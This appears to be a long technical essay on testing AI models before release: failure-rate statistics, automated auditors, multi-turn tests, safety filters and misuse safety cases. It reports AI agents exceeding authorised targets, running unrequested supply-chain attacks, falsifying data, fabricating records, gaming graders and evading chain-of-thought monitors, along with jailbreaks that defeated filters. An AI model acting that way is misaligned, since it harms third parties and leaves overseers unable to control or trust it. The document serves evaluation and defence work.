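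Suppose a developer tolerates a failure in 10 of every 100,000 replies and simulates 200,000 conversations. If the simulation were perfect, only sampling error would matter, and the model could pass with up to 12 failures, because the 95% upper limit would be 19.4, below the 20 tolerated. A margin of four for simulation error reduces that limit to 5, so the model can pass with only one failure. It would need a simulated rate of about 0.4 in 100,000 to have an 80% chance of passing. Simulating a million conversations would allow 16 failures, or 1.6 in 100,000, so more simulation can partly offset the effect of the margin.

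The margin of four is uncertain because it comes from 20 categories in a single release. Even if the categories were independent, the data would be compatible with about one in five future categories exceeding it. Applying the margin would also not have caught calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7, and four times that is 6.8, which is below the limit of 10, but the actual rate was 35.2.

A margin large enough for that error would reject almost every model. The developer can instead run the current model on its own conversations before the release and compare the result with its known failure rates, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. If the simulation misses the known rate in a category by more than the margin, the developer should use another test for that category instead of the forecast. This check can reveal errors in the environment that affect both models, but not problems that arise only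 with the new one.

If a gate compares the new model with the old one, testers can run both on the same conversations and apply a non-inferiority margin to the difference in failure rates. Errors that affect both models equally then largely cancel. The fixed ceiling on the failure rate still needs the wider margin, because it applies to the new model's rate rather than the difference. Neither rule covers failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, the limit OpenAI gives for what its simulations could measure.

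## Testing for rare and severe behaviour

Replaying 200,000 conversations shows how often a model invents facts, but has only a 0.2% chance of producing a failure that occurs once in 100 million replies. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that language models in public use process billions of requests a day. At one billion requests a day, such a failure would occur about ten times daily.

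Other failures are rare only because the conditions for them are rare. Suppose an agent breaks into other people's systems 10% of the time when it has internet access and is stuck on an impossible task, and one task in a million puts it in this situation. A million ordinary tasks would have only about a 10% chance of showing the failure, while thirty runs in this situation would have a 96% chance.

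Some failures would be unacceptable even once. If a model will answer a billion requests and its developer accepts a 1% chance of even one catastrophic reply, the failure rate must be below 1 in 100 billion. The zero-failure rule then requires 300 billion tests without a failure. No developer can run that many, so the evidence must come from something other than a sample of ordinary use.

OpenAI uses three methods to measure alignment, according to its December 2026 account. Fixed test sets track known failures from one model to the next. Observation of real and replayed work covers ordinary tasks. Automated auditors look for failures that are too rare to appear in that work, need conditions no existing test covers, or are too serious to risk in real use. When an audit finds a failure that the fixed tests miss, OpenAI confirms it and writes a new test for it. Jones and colleagues add a method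 that uses the worst results in a small sample to forecast the worst results at a much larger scale.

### Fixed tests built from known failures

A fixed test set gives every model the same tasks and scores the results by the same criteria. OpenAI used several on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a second model refuses to allow an agent's action, and the agent should stop or find a safer alternative. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol defied the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the agent meets a warning or an access restriction during an office task. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra's training ended, so its training could not have included them.

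Passing such a test is evidence only that the model now fails in this way, in similar situations, less often than a limit set by the number of runs. OpenAI says that seeing no failures does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. The warnings test also uses mostly low-stakes cases.

Comparisons with older models can also mislead, because a model will do badly on requests that were collected because they defeated it. Astra refused OpenAI's fixed set of adversarial prompts more often than the two older models did, but OpenAI notes that attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra could refuse more than the attacks it had trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used in training.

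Fixed tests become less useful over time. Test questions can leak into training data, and a newer model may detect that a scenario is artificial when an earlier one did not. Developers therefore have to keep writing new cases while preserving enough old ones to compare model versions.

### When a model behaves better in use than in the test

In OpenAI's study of warnings, models that often engaged in metagaming (reasoning about grading or monitoring) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This is the opposite of the usual fear about evaluation awareness, which is that it makes a model look safer in a test than it is in use.

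OpenAI says its experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what a test is for help explain the gap. A model that takes a blocked folder for part of a puzzle may conclude that the grader wants it to find a way in. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also raises the possibility that the model is careless because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In real work, the same model has a reason to take the warning at face value. A model can recognise a test without knowing which answer will score well, so this awareness can raise or lower the measured failure rate.

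The test still helped to rank the models, since those that scored better also tended to do better in production. This is possible when the gap between test and production is similar across models, or at least smaller than the differences between them. Suppose one model ignores 60% of warnings in the test and 30% in production, while another ignores 20% and 10%. The test overstates both rates by a factor of two but ranks the models correctly. If the second model ignored 40% in production, the ranking would be wrong too.

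Such a test is therefore safer for comparing candidates than for checking whether the failure rate is below an absolute limit. Developers can't assume that the result is a cautious upper limit, because the test may err in a different direction for deception or sabotage than it did for warnings. OpenAI also found that metagaming increased during some of the capability training for o3 and newer models, so the size of the gap may change between releases.

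### Testing whole conversations

Many safety tests send one prompt and grade one reply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, criticised this practice in a paper published on 13 November 2026. As Business Standard reports, the paper gives the example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless even though the conversation as a whole reveals a plan for a romance scam. A model may also refuse a request at first but grant it after several follow-up questions.

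Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Because failures are counted per conversation rather than per reply, a model that fails on 1% of replies, independently, would fail about 18% of 20-reply conversations. A developer who switches from single prompts to conversations has to set a new pass mark, and cannot treat the higher failure rate as a decline in safety.

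The choice of test can also affect which model looks safest. Cisco, which sells security products, reports that single-prompt results for 15 commercial models did not reliably predict how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts over several turns.

The paper also objects to using refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly, yet a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals alongside harmful replies. It also cautions that a grading model may mark a reply containing harmful information as safe because the reply includes a warning, which would lower the grader's recall in the cases that matter most.

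The examples illustrate these recommendations but do not establish how often gradual requests succeed in real use. Simulated users also differ from real ones. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts of ordinary failure rates. This is consistent with Anthropic's recommendations, because few ordinary users spend a conversation steering a model towards a scam. Longer tests are most useful for finding failures that depend on a user's persistence.

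### Searching with automated auditors

An auditor is a language model whose task is to make another model misbehave. It is given a concern, such as whether an agent will hide its mistakes, and then:

1. writes a task and a setting in which the failure might occur;
2. runs the model under test, often over many turns with simulated tools;
3. reads what the model did and alters the task or setting;
4. repeats this until it finds a failure or uses up its budget.

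People then check the result, because the auditor may have misread a harmless action. Anthropic has used Petri to search simulated workplaces in this way. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make the simulations more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests. OpenAI gives its auditors considerable computing power. Among other failures, they have found models that tried to cross the boundary of their test environment to recover lost data, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

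Finding a failure by search proves that a model can fail in that way, but not how often it will. Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 variations, finds one in which the model deletes a database, and sees the same failure in 5 of 20 repeat runs. The 25% failure rate applies only to that scenario. The rate in use is 25% multiplied by the share of real tasks that resemble the scenario, plus the share of real tasks that fail in other situations. The search measures neither of these shares. Jones and colleagues warn that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice.

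A severe failure may justify delaying a release even if testing has shown only that it is possible. The developer can still look for similar tasks in real records to judge whether the scenario is plausible, and check whether the filters would have stopped the action. OpenAI also uses failures found by its auditors to check its filters.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret than one that finds a problem, because the model may be safe or the auditor may have looked in the wrong place. Anthropic says that designing such scenarios involves too many choices for any single research team to explore them all. In 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during misconfigured hacking tests, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour,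 including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

When a search finds no faults, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds faults that are present. A developer can measure this by having one team train known faults into copies of a model and a second team try to find them without being told what they are. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious fault of a certain kind. If the second team finds 80% of planted faults of that kind, a search of the model that finds nothing reduces the chance to about 17%. If the team finds only 20%, the chance falls only to about 44%.

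A test needs at least 29 planted faults to show with 95% confidence that auditors find at least 90% of such faults, and with 29 they must find every one. The planted faults must resemble natural ones. A fault that a team trained in deliberately may appear in many situations, whereas a natural one may appear only under an unusual combination of task, tools and frustration. Developers can also use past incidents, by running the current audit on the old model and checking whether it finds the known failure. OpenAI's audit of replayed conversations passed one such check when it found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

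The time available and the model's awareness of being tested also limit a search. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra never falsified labels in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. But at maximum reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in about half of all samples in Apollo's tests. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

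### Extrapolating from the worst results in a small sample

A developer who sends 1,000 harmful requests and gets 1,000 refusals learns only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Jones and colleagues learn more from the same requests by measuring each one's elicitation probability, p(x), which is the chance that a randomly sampled reply to request x shows the unwanted behaviour. Two requests may both get a refusal when tried once, even though one produces the unwanted behaviour once in 500 attempts and the other once in ten billion.

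The method relies on a regularity in the highest of these probabilities. Each request gets a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which increases with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For many distributions, extreme value theory implies that the upper end follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. Among n requests, the worst one should lie roughly where S(ψ) = 1/n. Substituting this and solving for p gives a power law:

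−ln(p_worst) = C · n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Every tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies −ln(p_worst) by the same fraction. In the following invented example, the fraction is two-thirds.

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst request succeeds on one attempt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
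| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

An ordinary test of these 1,000 requests, with one reply each, would almost certainly find no failure. But according to the forecast, 100,000 similar requests will probably include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

The same curve also gives the share of requests whose chance of success exceeds a chosen level, and the chance of at least one failure when every request gets a single reply. The second quantity is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p), and it can be high even if each request is very unlikely to succeed. With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, it is 63%.

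To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from up to 90,000 others. For forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, the comparison used up to 500,000 requests in simulated use. In a separate experiment, they varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts the average logarithmic errors into factors.

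| Forecast | Average error | Error of comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of a specific harmful reply | 50× | 250× |
| Share of requests above a chosen chance of a harmful reply | 6–7× | 2,000–11,000× |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply (from 1,000 requests) | 20× | 320× |
| Highest chance of choosing a misaligned answer | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned answer | 11× | 13,000× |

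The average error, a factor of 50, is less serious than it seems. Many of the probabilities are tiny, so a forecast can be off by that much and still be right that the request is unlikely to work. The average is also raised by a minority of very large errors, as 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. That share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the comparison method. This matters because a low forecast makes the risk seem smaller than it is.

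Most of the harmful-reply forecasts concern one exact reply, whose probability the researchers could calculate directly from the model. But the same information in other words would serve a real user just as well. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they therefore sampled at least 100 replies to each request and looked for any that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. This method is more realistic, but testing 10,000 requests takes at least a million replies.

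The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample, so it accounts for greater volume but not for new kinds of request. Attackers who learn from each refusal break that assumption. Jones and colleagues also did not test extrapolation beyond a factor of about 1,000, and a large developer's daily traffic is a million times larger than a sample of 1,000 requests. A high forecast is a good reason to repair a model before release. A low forecast adds to the evidence for releasing it, but errors of tenfold or more are too common for the forecast alone to justify release when the failure would be catastrophic.

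### Two opposite results on GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI then built a fixed test modelled on the incident. At Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on this test, and Astra in 0%. The system card's figure for Sol is 55.4%, from the same test at maximum reasoning effort.

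Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, AISI published the opposite ranking from a test for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

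| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest problems in a hacking exercise | Difficult hacking challenges after earlier attempts have failed |
| Temptation | Two planted services outside the assigned target | Internet access that seems to be on by accident |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off | Cyber classifiers (filters against hacking) off |
| Counted as a failure | A substantial attack on a planted service | A completed supply-chain attack |
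| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both tests ran without the filters that OpenAI uses in its products, so these safeguards do not explain the difference, and neither figure estimates what customers will experience. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

The kind of temptation may explain more, since Astra may have learned to leave an exercise's own infrastructure alone but not outside software. OpenAI says that it built no training tasks to target its test or reproduce the incident, but that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Skill may also contribute, because AISI's figure covers only completed attacks and Astra is the more capable hacker. But skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity of any kind more often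 than the older models.

Astra's behaviour depended heavily on what it understood it was allowed to do. In results that AISI supplied for the system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly excluded it. The 12% rate under the unclear instructions is well below the later 29.2%, so the rate evidently also depends on details of the set-up or scoring. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

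AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its test. Other language models produced all the tool results, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly identifying errors in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 29.2% rate is little evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. In one hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. This confirms that such behaviour can occur outside a simulation, but it doesn't provide a rate for Astra, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and Sol took the other two.

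OpenAI's finding of zero attacks also has limits. In the same test, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases, which implies at least 400 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper limit on Astra's attack rate would be below about 0.75%, but only for the planted services and problems in this test. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, mocked OpenAI's bar charts for suggesting that its models would never cheat. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated the system card to clarify that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

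The two results are compatible and shouldn't be averaged. OpenAI's test is good evidence that Astra avoids one kind of misbehaviour that was common in Sol. AISI's test shows that Astra can take severe, unrequested action in another setting, but nobody can yet tell from the rate in that test how often this would happen in real use. A release gate for agents with internet access therefore can't rely on the zero rate in OpenAI's test. It has to require explicit limits on each task, and evidence that the filters and the system's isolation will stop the agent when it exceeds them.

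## Testing the filters that screen requests, answers and actions

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters off, so its results don't show how often those filters would have stopped an attack. A developer who relies on filters to make a model safe enough for release has to test them too, alone and together with the model.

### Where filters sit

| Position | What the filter examines | What it can do |
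|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's message, before the model answers | Refuse to pass the message on |
| Answer | The reply, while the model writes it | Stop the reply partway |
| Agent action | A command or tool call, before it runs | Block it or ask a person |
| Account | A user's requests over time | Warn, restrict or ban the user |

OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra combine filters with the model's trained refusals and a later search for abuse. It also treats accounts more cautiously if it considers them higher-risk. thezvi reports that OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. A test run from an ordinary account doesn't cover either group.

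Testing the layers separately shows which of them the system depends on. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, replayed a sample of attacks that people had written against one of Anthropic's models. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. A filter on requests reduced it to 2%, and a second filter, on answers, reduced it to 0.5%. If those filters stopped working, the system would lose almost all its protection against these attacks.

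Multiplying the failure rates of a model and its filter gives their combined failure rate only if the two fail independently. If the model answers 14% of attacks and the filter misses 5%, multiplying gives 0.7%. But up to 5% of attacks could get through if those that defeat the filter also defeat the model.

The connections between the parts can also fail. A software fault at Anthropic let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the answer filter had flagged a reply, which made it seem that one tester had beaten the filters completely. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that such faults can make even a perfect filter ineffective, and recommend testing the system from end to end.

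A combined test also has to allow for repeated attempts. If a filter stops 95% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one action past it.

### What to measure

Most filters give each case a score and block those above a threshold set by the developer. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also blocks more harmless ones, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate means much without the other. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping extra refusals on public chat data below fixed limits.

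Filters also require extra computation and slow replies. Chat services usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, so an answer filter has to judge unfinished text or make the user wait. Testers should grade whatever reached the user before the filter blocked the answer, because part of a dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

To assess the risk of deliberate misuse, developers also need to know how much effort it takes a skilled person to get past the safeguards, and how useful the resulting answers are. Cunningham and colleagues found that evading a filter can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions without an attack, but 32% and 49% under two attacks of the kind that evaded earlier filters. Other attacks may reduce the model's capability less.

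### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of which are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. This may be acceptable if a flag only blocks one reply, since 99.9% of harmless requests go through. Banning every flagged user or reporting them to the police would not be acceptable. People could check the flags, but at two minutes each, the 10,000 flags would take about 340 hours.

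Looking at several requests from the same account helps distinguish attackers from harmless users. A harmless user who sends 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three. An attacker who keeps sending harmful requests has an 86% chance of collecting three flags before one gets through. These figures assume that errors are independent, but they often aren't. A chemistry teacher, for example, may trigger the same false flag every day. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so a gate should set a separate false-positive limit for people whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

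Testers need different data to measure a filter's recall and its false-positive rate. Because almost all real requests are harmless, the share of requests that a filter flags in a shadow trial is close to its false-positive rate. In the example, the filter flags 0.101% of all requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Real traffic contains too few known harmful requests to measure recall, so testers have to write or collect them. By the zero-failure rule, a filter has to catch all of 59 independent harmful requests to show a recall of at least 95%, and all of 299 to show at least 99%. If a model grades the results, testers also have to correct for the grader's mistakes.

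### How a shift can double the misses

Now suppose that a fifth of the harmful requests arrive in a language in which the filter's recall is only 70%. The filter misses 4 of the 80 requests in the original language and 6 of the 20 in the new one. Overall recall falls from 95% to 90%, and misses double from 5 to 10. The total number of flags barely changes, from about 10,095 to 10,090, so a developer who watches only that total will not notice the extra misses.

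Attackers can also choose their language. If they all learn about the weakness and switch languages, the filter will miss 30 requests instead of 10. The gate therefore needs a minimum recall for each language and for every other change that attackers can exploit.

| Shift | What to test |
|---|---|
| Language | The same harmful and harmless requests in every supported language |
| Format | Every kind of input the product accepts, including code, images and files |
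| Long conversations | Full-length conversations as well as short exchanges |
| New topics | Both error rates for each topic added to the filter's rules |
| New underlying model | All earlier tests, repeated with the new model |
| Attackers who adapt | Skilled people who can learn from each failed attempt |

False-positive rates can change too. Cunningham and colleagues set two filter systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's real traffic. The topic a filter covers can matter even more. Sharma and colleagues used the same training method with two sets of rules. The filters for chemical weapons raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, while those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

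### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers mainly against universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues consider these especially dangerous because a complex weapons project requires answers to many questions, and a novice cannot tell which answers are wrong.

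The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to generate harmful and harmless examples. The developers translate and reword these examples to add variety, then train a request filter and an answer filter on them. The answer filter updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score exceeds a threshold.

The 2025 paper describes two versions, and the best results come from different ones.

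| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | About 183 active testers, an estimated 4,720 hours | 5,681 stored jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model | Over 95% of attempts blocked, compared with 14% without the filters |
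| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |

The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but it refused too much to be released. The later version was practical, adding 23.7% to the model's computation, but people had not attacked it directly. The stored attempts included kinds of attack absent from its training data, but nobody could adapt them to exploit its mistakes. Its refusal rate is also uncertain because 0.38% of the 5,000 sampled conversations is only 19, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.6%.

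Even the testers' results against the prototype are hard to interpret. The estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 and relies partly on hours the testers reported themselves. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five. They concluded that the most successful testers had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading instead of defeating the filters. A high score therefore did not always mean a useful answer, and the count of successful attacks may be too high.

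### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues first found attacks that got past the 2025 design because its answer filter processed answers without the request. They then replaced the request filter with an "exchange classifier", which processes the request and keeps evaluating the answer in the context of that request as the model writes it. The new classifier resisted attacks better than the earlier filters but cost 50% more to run.

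To reduce computation, the system runs a filter that needs little of it before one that needs more. In the final design, the first filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model already computes while writing a reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a second language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can therefore send many harmless exchanges to the second filter without causing refusals. But the second filter never receives the exchanges that the probe misses, so the whole system cannot catch more harmful exchanges than the probe does.

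| System | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic | Cost relative to earlier filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two language-model filters | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and second filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one such attack, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions.

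The 3.5% figure is a share of the earlier filters' compute, not the model's. If those filters added about 23.7% to the model's compute, as the practical 2025 version did, the new system adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than it first appears. The new rate comes from a month-long shadow trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter.

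The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than it appears in the table. If the final system had been as easy to break as the earlier design, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance, even if every attempt were independent. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed half of the questions and the rewards between the tests.

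Failing to find a universal jailbreak also does not show that one would be very hard to find. If testers found them at a constant rate, 1,736 hours without one would still be compatible with a rate of one every 580 hours. For example, the system with two language-model filters had a bounty programme that paid for successful attacks. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

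The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, so the overall refusal rate on real traffic may understate the burden on scientists. It also uses the internal numbers of one model, so a developer who changes the model must at least retest the probe and will probably have to retrain it.

### Results for OpenAI's 2026 models

On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI reports that Astra also resists jailbreaks better over longer tasks. The 91.5% covers refusals by the model itself, so it doesn't show how well the filters work.

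In the GPT-6.2 system card, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the next version lost some of this resistance to jailbreaks, and says that it adjusted when GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse high-risk requests. This statement doesn't say how large the loss was or how the adjustment affected harmless requests, and anyone judging the adjustment needs both figures.

The same release also better resisted attackers, who sometimes try to extract a model's hidden chain of thought so that they can train another model on it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test used automated attackers that adapt, so it was more demanding than a fixed list of prompts. It doesn't show whether the new model or the new safeguards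 caused the improvement. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, so limits on accounts still matter.

These results concern different attacks, so the second does not compensate for the first. A gate that averaged them could hide the regression.

A new model could also weaken a filter on agents' actions without anyone changing the filter, if the filter's recall depends mainly on the chain of thought. OpenAI monitors its agents' actions and chains of thought, but in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read the chain of thought. Thezvi expects that, for now, monitors that also see the actions will catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Developers should therefore measure an action filter's recall both with and without the chain of thought.

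### AISI's five principles and template

A list of test results doesn't tell a developer whether the safeguards are good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for reaching that judgment:

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a usage rule, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them. It also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
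2. **Describe the safeguards.** Some stop users from obtaining harmful output, some keep dangerous users out, and others maintain the protection over time.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include red-teaming, stored attacks and automated tests. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or review it.
4. **Plan further tests.** The developer decides how it will reassess the safeguards as new jailbreaks appear.
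5. **Judge whether this is enough.** The developer explains why the evidence and the plan meet the requirement, and ideally shares this explanation with outside reviewers and publishes a version without sensitive details.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template that turns the principles into questions for the developer to answer. The paper presents it as a lightweight aid to more consistent and rigorous assessment. Filling in the template can expose a missing argument, but the requirement still comes from the developer's own commitments and usage rules, so a developer that sets a weak requirement can follow all five steps and still release an unsafe system.

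### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, shows how a developer could use numbers to complete the fifth step. Its example is a fictional assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the system would need. Testers then try to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how many each tester has had answered as time passes. Bans would interrupt the exercise, so when the safeguards would have banned a tester, the developer adds time to that tester's record instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

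The developer then estimates how many people would persist despite the extra work. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected damage per year is

Risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards change p(t) by making the same progress take longer. If someone would make Q requests a day without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes an extra time E(r), then

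p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

The risk that the assistant adds is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded assistant and the risk with no assistant at all.

In this invented example, people make 50 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the person finishes the necessary work and no chance otherwise.

| Situation | Days of work | People who persist | Expected successes per year |
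|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Assistant after a jailbreak spreads | 70 | 17% | 0.85 |

Suppose the developer tolerates at most 0.1 additional successes per year. The safeguarded assistant adds 0.05, so it passes. After the jailbreak spreads, it adds 0.70, seven times the limit.

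Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the threshold in force after release, while testers look for new jailbreaks, including ones that others have published or are selling. If the estimate approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within one month was fast enough. They acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary.

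### Weak links in the argument

The result depends heavily on the estimate of how many people persist, a number nobody can measure directly. If 6% of people in the example would work for 120 days instead of 4%, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.15 successes and fails the test. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can use pessimistic values, but overly pessimistic ones would block releases needlessly. The developer should at least report which plausible values would reverse the decision.

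The argument also assumes that the testers are, on average, more skilled than individual novices. Even if this is true, the argument may underestimate the danger, because novices can use a jailbreak that a skilled stranger has found. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a team of 100 has about a 1% chance of finding one, but among 100,000 users somebody almost certainly will. Continued testing and searching for published jailbreaks address this problem, but they may miss a group that keeps its discovery private.

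The one-month deadline starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk. So in the simulation, a developer that took ten weeks to notice the jailbreak and another month to respond would miss the three-month limit. The main evidence that the developer will respond in time is its own stated procedure. Clymer and colleagues recommend a rehearsal, and an outside reviewer could ask for one and check how long it took.

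The average number of hours per request can be misleading too. A jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find but then works on every request adds only about four working days to the whole project. In the fictional case, the developer retrains its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours, so an attacker might have to start again. A separate test is needed to show whether this retraining would also stop variations of the same attack.

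In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that the model was unlikely to behave differently under test, partly because language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Astra's evaluation awareness has since weakened this assumption.

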